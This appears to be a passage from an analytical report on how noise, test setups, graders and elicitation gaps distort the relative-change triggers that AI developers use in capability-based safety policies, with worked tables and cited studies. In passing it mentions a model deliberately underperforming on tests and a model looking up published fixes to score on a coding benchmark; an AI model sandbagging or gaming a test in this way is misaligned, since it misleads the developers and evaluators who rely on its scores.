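In Miller's first worked example, which assumes no answer noise, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. In the second, with 198 questions and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model, answering every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both examples set ω² to 1/9, which appears to be a slip. With 1/12, the first would need about 727 questions, and the minimum detectable effect in the second would fall from 12.9 points to 6.8. With either value, a test of 200 questions with one answer each will often fail to detect a ten-point improvement.

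A 20% relative rise is ten percentage points from a baseline of 50%, but only two from a baseline of 10%. Sampling error in percentage points is also smaller for scores near 10%, but not nearly small enough to make a two-point rise detectable with 198 questions.

### The error in a ratio

A relative-change trigger divides one noisy score by another. In the opening example, the developer's trigger fires at 25% above a baseline of 40 tasks out of 100. If the old model's true rate were 40% and the developer knew it, an unchanged model would reach 50 tasks about 3% of the time. But the developer only has a score. If the old model happened to solve only 35 tasks, the trigger would fire at 44, and an unchanged model would have about a 24% chance of reaching that. Averaged over all the scores the old model might have had, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, so most of the false alarms in this example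 come from noise in the baseline score.

For a 20% trigger, the condition "new score ÷ old score is at least 1.2" is the same as "new score − 1.2 × old score is at least zero". The variance of that quantity, when the models answer different questions, is:

[p₂(1 − p₂) + 1.44 × p₁(1 − p₁)] / n

The 1.44 is 1.2 squared. If the model hasn't changed, the baseline therefore contributes 59% of the variance.

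The error relative to the threshold depends heavily on the baseline score. With 198 questions per model and no true change, the typical error in the ratio is about 30% at a baseline of 10%, 10% at a baseline of 50%, and 5% at a baseline of 80%. A threshold of 20% is therefore smaller than the typical error when the baseline is 10%.

The table gives the probability that a 20% trigger fires. It assumes that each model answers a different set of 198 independent questions, that each question is answered once and marked right or wrong, and that sampling errors are normally distributed. Exact binomial probabilities differ from these by less than one percentage point.

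| Baseline (true rate) | No true change | True rise of 10% | True rise of 20% | True rise of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 12% | 28% | 50% | 87% |
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 8% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 0.02% | 3% | 50% | Impossible |

If a rise of 20% is the smallest that matters, the first two columns of probabilities are false-alarm rates. An unchanged model sets off the trigger more than a quarter of the time when its baseline score is 10%, but almost never when it is 80%. This is awkward for a safety rule, because a developer would hope to get an early warning while scores are low.

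A trigger set at 20% misses a true rise of exactly 20% half the time, whatever the baseline score. Adding questions to the test doesn't help, because the measured rise is still as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. A developer that wants to catch 20% rises reliably has to set the trigger below 20%.

How far below 20% the trigger must be set to catch a true 20% rise depends on the baseline. To catch that rise four times out of five with 198 questions and a baseline of 50%, the trigger would have to fire at a measured rise of about 11%, and it would then fire for 15% of unchanged models. At a baseline of 10%, it would have to fire even when the measured score had fallen by 5%. It would then fire for 58% of unchanged models, so the developer might as well run the full assessment every time.

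With enough questions, a developer can keep both false alarms and misses rare. Suppose it wants a false-alarm rate of 5% for unchanged models and an 80% chance of catching a true 20% rise. With the trigger set at a rise of about 13%, it would need roughly 350 questions per model at a baseline score of 50%, and 3,250 at a baseline of 10%.

Many tests of dangerous or advanced capabilities are much smaller than that. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with 33 questions. On a test that size, a 20% trigger would fire for about a quarter of unchanged models even at a baseline of 50%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions, so sampling error would almost never produce a 20% rise, but it can still make small gaps between models uncertain. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the published MMLU scores of nine models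 and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, each of about one point, were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. A paired analysis of the individual questions might have confirmed some of those gaps, but only total scores were available.

### What pairing and repeated answers do to the trigger

A developer can reduce false alarms without writing new questions. The next table shows the false-alarm rate of the same 20% trigger when the model hasn't become more capable overall. It assumes that question noise and answer noise each make up half the variance of a score, as in Wang's statistical model, and that the two models' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's example.

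| Baseline (true rate) | Different questions, one answer | Same questions, one answer | Same questions, ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% | 5% |
| 30% | 12% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

Pairing alone helps less than you might expect, because it doesn't remove any answer noise. Combined with ten answers per question, it roughly halves the false-alarm rate at a baseline of 10%. It also increases the chance of catching a true 40% rise from that baseline, from 71% to 85%.

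These figures are sensitive to the correlation. On the math test MATH500, Wang found that the question noise left after pairing was typically less than half the answer noise, which suggests a correlation of at least 0.75. At that value, the 14% in the last column falls to 8%. Two versions of one model could be even more alike. In a comparison of training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), the question noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the answer noise.

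The developer could also test the old model on many more questions. If the baseline were known exactly, the false-alarm rate at 10% would fall from 27% to 17% with no extra testing of the new model.

Grouped questions have the opposite effect. At a baseline of 50%, the false-alarm rate would rise from 4% to 17% if the standard error were 1.9 times as large, as on MGSM, and to 28% if it were three times as large, as on DROP. These figures assume that the two models get separate groups of questions. If they get the same groups, some of the extra noise cancels.

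### The dispute over small tests

All of this relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends it for any evaluation with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that developers shouldn't rely on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which are increasingly common because expert-written tasks are expensive.

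One study simulated 80,000 test results, with between 3 and 100 questions each, from imaginary models whose true success rates were known, and checked how often each kind of confidence interval contained the true rate. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the result were certain. This happened on a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools.

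Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian method that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For a model that solves none of 50 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%, which is more sensible than concluding that the success rate is exactly zero. They also note that the theorem covers averages and differences between averages, but not ratios or odds ratios. A relative-change trigger uses a ratio, but rewriting the condition as a difference, as above, avoids part of the problem.

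The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the standard method is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, and they deliberately don't name a number of questions that is always enough. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. Wang is comfortable with the normal approximation for tests with more than about 100 questions.

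For the 20% trigger with 198 questions, using exact probabilities instead of the normal approximation changes the table by less than a percentage point, but the choice matters a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose the old and new models both have a true success rate of 2% on a 50-task test. There is a 36% chance that the old model solves nothing. Because 20% above zero is still zero, the rule taken literally would then fire whatever the new model did, and the exact false-alarm rate is 48%. If the rule requires at least one success after a baseline of zero, the rate is 35%, and if it can't fire from zero at all, the rate is 11%. The normal approximation gives 45% and doesn't show that the treatment of a zero baseline matters.

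With the Bayesian method, a developer could also base the trigger on the probability that the true rise was at least 20%, rather than on whether the measured rise was at least 20%. It could act if that probability exceeded, say, 30%. The developer would then have to state how much risk of a miss it accepts, which a threshold on the measured rise doesn't require.

### Noise from the grader

Many evaluations have no answer key, so another AI model, called a judge, grades the answers. A different judge might grade them differently, and asking more questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge.

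Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much each step of an evaluation adds to the total error. In one test, three AI judges repeatedly graded 141 responses from four models to prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using different wordings of the grading instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, disagreement between judges about particular responses for another 17%, and the wording by itself for less than 0.5%.

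In his safety test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Other work cites a range of 40% to 60% from the same study, probably from an earlier version. If the reported error is 40% too small, the real error is 1.7 times as large, and if it is 70% too small, the real error is 3.3 times as large.

Extra data can make the intervals more misleading. Messing used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and had AI judges score them too. With one judge and one set of instructions, 95% intervals based on 100 comparisons contained the average result across all judges and instructions reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the result from that one judge and set of instructions.

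Multiplying the trigger's standard error by 1.7 or 3.3 would be wrong, however, because Messing's correction is for a score meant to hold for other judges as well. When a developer uses the same judge for the old and new models, much of the judge's bias cancels. Jerry Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared models before and after further training this way and found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability, not the judge.

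An error shared by both scores cancels less completely in a ratio than in a difference. Suppose a lenient judge adds three points to every score, so that a true rise from 10% to 12% becomes a rise from 13% to 15%. The difference is still two points, but the relative rise falls from 20% to about 15%, and a trigger set at a 20% relative rise no longer fires.

On a sample of MMLU questions, which have an answer key, Messing found that about 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions and less than 3% from the wording of the prompt, so adding questions is the best way to reduce the error. On the safety test, by contrast, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error roughly in half, at nine times the cost.

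Jerry Kaplan also ran a "null test", comparing two independent samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Any developer could test a trigger this way by running its old model repeatedly, treating each run as a new model, and counting how often the trigger fires. That would measure false alarms directly, without assumptions about distributions. But if every run used the same questions and judge, the count would leave out question noise and most judge noise, so it would be a lower bound on the false-alarm rate for a test with fresh questions.

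### How often developers report error bars

An outsider can check whether a jump exceeds the noise only if the developer publishes the number of questions and some measure of error. Academic benchmarks rarely include a measure of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. The review excluded most benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

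There is less evidence on model reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Reed and colleagues had picked reports with unusually detailed documentation, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They also thought that reports were becoming more detailed, and three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about practice in late 2026.

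*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, covered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. The audit did not count error bars, and there appears to be no such count for recent model reports.

Published error bars may cover only part of the noise in a score. Messing notes that SWE-bench reports scores without intervals, and that OpenAI's system cards calculate theirs by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which OpenAI says "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, also bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. On its leaderboard, those intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added the variation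 between tasks and between the software setups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

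## Differences caused by prompts, tools and test setup

A test setup is everything in a test besides the model: the prompt, tools, time and token limits, hardware and grading. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) Suppose a model scores 40% in a developer's old setup and 50% in its new one. If the developer switches setups when it tests a new model, a trigger set at a 25% relative increase in score will fire even if the new model is no better.

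Adding questions reduces sampling error, but not the error caused by changes in the test setup. The ten-point shift could pass for noise on a 100-question test, but with 10,000 questions the developer would measure it precisely and mistake it for progress.

measured change = true change + (s₂ − s₁) + sampling error

Here s₁ is the number of points the setup adds to or subtracts from the old model's score, and s₂ is the same for the new model. Testing both models in one setup removes the middle term only if that setup affects them equally.

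Significance tests can't correct for this either. Chandrahas, who reanalyzed nine MMLU scores, notes that their source didn't disclose whether all nine came from the same setup.

### Early studies of prompt wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied prompt details that shouldn't matter, such as capitalization, the punctuation after a label like "Passage", and whether answer options have letters or numbers. For each of 53 tasks, they kept the instructions and worked examples fixed and tested ten randomly chosen formats. The median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Testing more formats could have widened these gaps but not narrowed them.

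The format could also change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so a developer could have presented significant evidence that either model was better by choosing the format.

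*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions and collecting 6.5 million answers. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the edit would double the ratio of the larger model's score to the smaller one's, even though both models always had the same prompt.

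The formatting results allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If scores are normally distributed across formats, a 7.5-point gap between the best and worst of ten formats implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If two equally capable models each get one random format, and the trigger is a 20% relative increase from a baseline score of 20% (to 24%), it would fire about 15% of the time even with unlimited questions. With 198 questions, the differences between formats would raise the false-alarm rate from 18% to about 25%. These are new calculations, and they assume that a format's effects on the two models are unrelated (Sclar and colleagues found a weak correlation) and that scores vary as much at a 20% baseline as on a typical task.

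### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Much of the early sensitivity may have come from crude grading. Many older evaluations checked for an exact string, or compared the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options instead of grading its written answer. A model that gave the right answer in an unexpected form got no credit.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another AI model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation.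 It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

A rule-based grader can also be a remedy. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, one that recognized equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the AI judge's.

Prompt wording still changed some answers. When people marked the answers by hand, only 73% of questions had consistently right or consistently wrong answers across all 12 prompts, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These changes mostly canceled out in the total score. If the standard deviation across prompts is one point instead of 2.4, the 15% false-alarm rate above falls to about 0.5%.

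This is good evidence that prompt wording matters less than the early studies suggested, at least for questions with a definite answer. But the newest model in the study dates from April 2025, and the result may not extend to open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), for example, models invent alien creatures and are scored on how unusual the creatures are. The three AI judges agreed closely, but rewording the prompt changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points on the benchmark's own scale. The benchmark's designers advise against comparing scores from different wordings.

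### Hardware, internet access and grading

Setup matters more when the model is an agent that works through a task in many steps, running programs and installing software. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on computing resources, keeping the tasks and the software around the model the same. The score was six percentage points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

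The scores differed for two reasons. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any task that briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut those errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Raising the allowance further made the test easier, because the model could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, and its score rose by almost four more points.

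A six-point rise is a 25% relative increase from a baseline of 24%, but only 10% from a baseline of 60%. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, providing five times the memory changed scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends skepticism about any gap under three points unless the setups are documented and match.

Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces that noise, but it would not remove the effect of a memory limit.

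Internet access can affect a model's score more than its memory does. Cursor, which makes coding software, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix, rather than working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A developer who tested Composer 2.5 with these restrictions and later without them would have measured a 38% relative rise, even though the model hadn't changed.

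Repairs to a benchmark can also change scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and some tasks that no model had solved became solvable. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so repairing that benchmark would probably change its scores too.

Developers sometimes run only part of a test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 67% to 71% on the full set.

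### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, uses two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The second setup, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that a model's developer built for managing long tasks. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

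*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A trigger that compared these scores would register a jump of 29.7 percentage points, or 42%, even though both came from the same model.

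In practice the developer would be comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. The result of a 25% trigger then depends on which scores the developer compares:

| Setup for GPT-6 Astra | Setup for GPT-6.2 Astra | Change in score | Relative change | 25% trigger |
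|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 62.7% to 70.3% | +12% | Stays silent |
| Adapter | Adapter | 99.9% to 100% | +0.1% | Stays silent |
| Standard | Adapter | 62.7% to 100% | +59% | Fires |
| Adapter | Standard | 99.9% to 70.3% | −30% | Stays silent |

The trigger fires only when the developer gives the new model the better setup. Giving the old model the better setup could instead hide a large improvement. The adapter comparison is also nearly useless because the old model had already reached the ceiling.

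News outlets made the mistake of comparing scores from different setups when GPT-6 Astra came out. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared the new model's 99.9% with the adapter to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. That made the rise look almost thirteenfold, when it was eightfold with both models on the standard setup. Either figure would have set off any plausible trigger, so mixing the setups exaggerated the jump without changing the decision. Mixing setups is more likely to change the decision when the true improvement is small, as it was between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

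Anyone who takes scores from a public table can easily repeat the mistake. The results table on ARC Prize's website lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without labeling the setup. GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78% is in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100%.

The amount of reasoning a developer allows can also produce a false jump. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. The score rose 62% in relative terms from medium to maximum, with no change in the model. With the adapter, the same model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of reasoning effort in one setup and subtract it from scores in another.

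Changing the reasoning level can also change the baseline after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and TNW reports that the higher score came from a reasoning level the company doesn't sell. A trigger set at a 25% relative increase would fire at a score of about 7% with the original baseline and about 14% with the revised one.

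### Counting one correct answer or several

Scores also depend on the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one AI model had answered wrongly. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

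If a developer scored its old model on consistency and its new one on single tries, a rise from 86% to 97% would look like a 13% relative improvement. A trigger set at 25% relative improvement couldn't fire, because that would require a score above 100%. A trigger based on the reduction in errors probably would fire, since the error rate would appear to fall by 79%, from 14% to 3%.

Requiring consistency also makes a test more sensitive to changes near its maximum score. If a model has the same chance of success on every question and must be right five times in a row, a rise from 96% to 98% on single tries becomes a rise from 82% to 90%. The relative rise is then 11% instead of 2%. Real models fail repeatedly on some questions and hardly ever on others, so the actual effect would be smaller.

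The better rule, like the better scale, depends on whether someone could retry until an attempt works. Whichever rule is used, it needs to be the same for both models.

### Rerunning the old model

The most direct remedy is to run the old model again in the new setup. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), researchers reran a small coding model every time they tested a modified version, in the same job queue. On 128 tasks with four attempts each, the original model succeeded 103 times in one session and 97 in another. On 48 tasks with two attempts each, it succeeded 19, 21 and 20 times. The largest relative difference between runs on the same set was 11%, well below a 25% trigger. Because the tasks in each set stayed the same, these figures leave out the noise from the choice of questions.

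A developer needs to rerun the old model only after some kinds of changes to a test. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what users must do with old results. If the tasks, prompts, tools or resource limits change, users have to rerun the models. If only the grading changes, they can regrade the saved attempts, and if only the documentation changes, they can keep the old scores.

The main objection, which OpenAI raised about GPT-5.6 Sol, is that a setup can suit one model and handicap another. The model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that it scored 38.3% with its reasoning kept and long conversations condensed. That would be almost a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)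 describes a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of puzzles.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

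Cursor's figures show that the objection can matter for a trigger. Suppose Composer 2.5 were a developer's old model and Opus 4.8 its new one. The new model's score is 17% higher with open internet access and 35% higher with the restrictions, so a trigger set at 25% would fire only in the restricted test. Each comparison uses the same setup for both models, so matching the setups doesn't settle which one to use. The restricted test is the better measure of programming ability because it gives less credit for looking up the answer.

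Those two models come from different companies, but a developer's own successive models may also respond differently to the same setup. The early prompt studies found opposite effects within the Flan-T5 family and reversals within LLaMA-2. Terminal-Bench also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had difficulty staying within its output limit. A limit that hardly affects one Claude model can therefore restrict another.

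The developer can check for this by running both models in both setups. If the relative change is on the same side of the threshold each time, the setup doesn't affect the decision. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 pass this check, with rises of 12% and 0.1%, although the saturated adapter test adds little evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also pass. The rise between them is eightfold on the standard setup and, if the scores are comparable, about 2.6-fold in the setups that keep their reasoning. For a pair like Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.8, the developer needs a rule written in advance. Acting if either comparison crosses the threshold would prevent some misses but cause more false alarms.

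### Averaging over prompts and reporting the spread

A developer can treat prompt wording as another source of random error and average over it. If the standard deviation across prompts is τ, the standard deviation of an average over m randomly chosen prompts is τ/√m. In the earlier example with unlimited questions, using five prompt formats per model instead of one would cut the false-alarm rate from 15% to about 1%. With 198 questions, the rate would fall only from 25% to 20%, because most of the remaining noise comes from the questions. The developer can average over prompts without extra computation by dividing the questions among the prompts at random.

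An average across prompts can still favor one model. Mizrahi and colleagues found that on one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each used its best prompt, but had lower averages because they did badly with many of the paraphrases. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the measure to fit the purpose. The average describes what a typical user would get, while the best prompt comes closer to what a determined person could get, which is usually what matters for a safety rule. But the best of many noisy scores will be too high, so the developer should choose each model's best prompt on one set of questions and score it on another.

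Averaging scores makes less sense when setups differ in tools or hardware. The average of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is 81.3%, which doesn't reflect its performance in either setup. Reporting the spread is more useful, and ARC Prize has promised to do this by publishing both scores with labels. For a trigger, the developer would report the relative change in each matched setup, so that outsiders could see whether the decision depended on the choice of setup.

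A reported range of scores covers only the setups that someone has tried. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's July results. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, later reported 99.95% for the same model with their own setup. If the puzzles were comparable, the score more than tripled without further training.

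## Scores that understate what a model can do

Two models tested in the same setup may show different shares of their ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model could get and the score it did get. If a model could solve 50 of 100 tasks with good prompts, suitable tools and enough time, but solves only 40 in the developer's test, the gap is 10 percentage points.

The highest score a model can reach depends on who is using it and how much they spend. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore defines a success rate only for a stated combination of tasks, information, environment, supporting software and computing budget. For a safety rule, the relevant conditions are those available to the people the developer is worried about, who may have more patience or money than the testing team. A model might also score low because it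 deliberately underperforms, and better prompts or tools wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

### How the gaps change the ratio

An absolute threshold is affected only by the new model's gap, but a relative-change trigger is affected by the old model's gap as well. Let e₁ be the share of its achievable score that the old model got in the test, and e₂ the same share for the new model. Then:

measured ratio = true ratio × (e₂ / e₁)

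If the shares are equal, the measured ratio is right, even when both shares are low. But the developer doesn't know either share and won't learn it by adding questions.

The table applies a 25% trigger to three invented cases. A true rise of 25% or more is the change that matters.

| Case | Old model could score / did score | New model could score / did score | True rise | Measured rise | Result |
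|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 50% / 30% | 60% / 40% | 20% | 33% | False alarm |
| Larger gap for the new model | 50% / 40% | 70% / 48% | 40% | 20% | Miss |
| Smaller gap for the new model | 50% / 35% | 52% / 47% | 4% | 34% | False alarm |

With equal gaps, both models lose 20 points. The difference between them is still 10 points, but the baseline is smaller, so the same difference looks like a larger rise. (The lenient judge in the earlier example had the opposite effect, because it added points to both scores.)

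When the new model's score understates its ability by more than the old model's did, a real improvement may not show up in the scores. This could happen if the developer took months to learn how to prompt the old model but tested the new one in a week. If the testing team gets better at its job between models, the new model can score higher without being more capable, which sets off a false alarm. That alarm is still useful because it shows that the old model was more capable than its assessment indicated, so the developer should probably look at that assessment again.

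### How large the gaps are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It compares them by estimating how much more training computation would have given the same improvement. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each math problem, and a second model picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the technique helped at least as much as a roughly 26-fold increase in training computation.

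Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A single technique was therefore often worth more than the fourfold rise in effective compute that then required new tests under Anthropic's policy. However, Davidson and colleagues took their data from the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers have reason to choose benchmarks that flatter their own work. Many of the gains also applied only to a narrow kind of task. One of the team's estimates was a factor of 1.2 million, and they called some of their figures implausibly high.

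METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required it to act as an agent. The raw pretrained version succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time with the same simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take one step after another). Success rose to 38% when METR added better tools and prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. That gain was not statistically significant, but taken at face value it is a 27% relative rise, which would set off a 25% trigger with no change to the model being tested.

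More recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual and let them submit more than one answer. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half the attempts the researchers told it whether each answer was right.

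| Benchmark | Gain from exceeding the usual token budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Relative gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 11% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 71% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 19% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 27% |

Repeated submissions alone would set off a 25% trigger on two of these four benchmarks. Without feedback, the relative gain falls to 39% on Humanity's Last Exam and 24% on SWE-bench Pro. Even then, the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, so some of the gain would help only a user who can recognize a correct answer. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

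The gains also varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of 11.0 points around the average gain on FrontierMath and 10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the averages. For a relative trigger, that variation is a bigger problem than the average gain, because it makes e₁ and e₂ different.

Some attempts to raise a model's score gain very little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether models perform better with their developers' own coding software than with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. The two models it tested did not. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of resampled results, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon.

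AISI's results for software are consistent with this. *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, but the usual budgets for those tests already go up to 7 million or more, and McFadyen and colleagues found little further gain beyond them. If a developer tests programming with a generous token limit, its scores may therefore understate only slightly what the model could do with more computing time. The same developer's cybersecurity scores could understate it by much more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solvable only with between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

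### Whether newer models have larger gaps

Some evidence suggests that newer models gain proportionally more from better testing, which would keep the gaps from cancelling in the ratio. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues similarly noticed that step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones. A fixed, tight budget should therefore tend to hide real improvements, as in the second case in the first table.

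AISI's time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, which use an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. For one recent model, AISI found that the horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The frontier horizon is therefore about 3 times the other model's on the small budget and 3.5 times on the large one.

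The small budget understates each horizon by a factor of six or seven, but it understates the ratio between them by only about 14%, and rounding in AISI's figures could account for all of that. A doubling trigger would fire on either budget. This is a point in favor of relative triggers, since an absolute threshold applied to the small-budget score would be off by a factor of seven.

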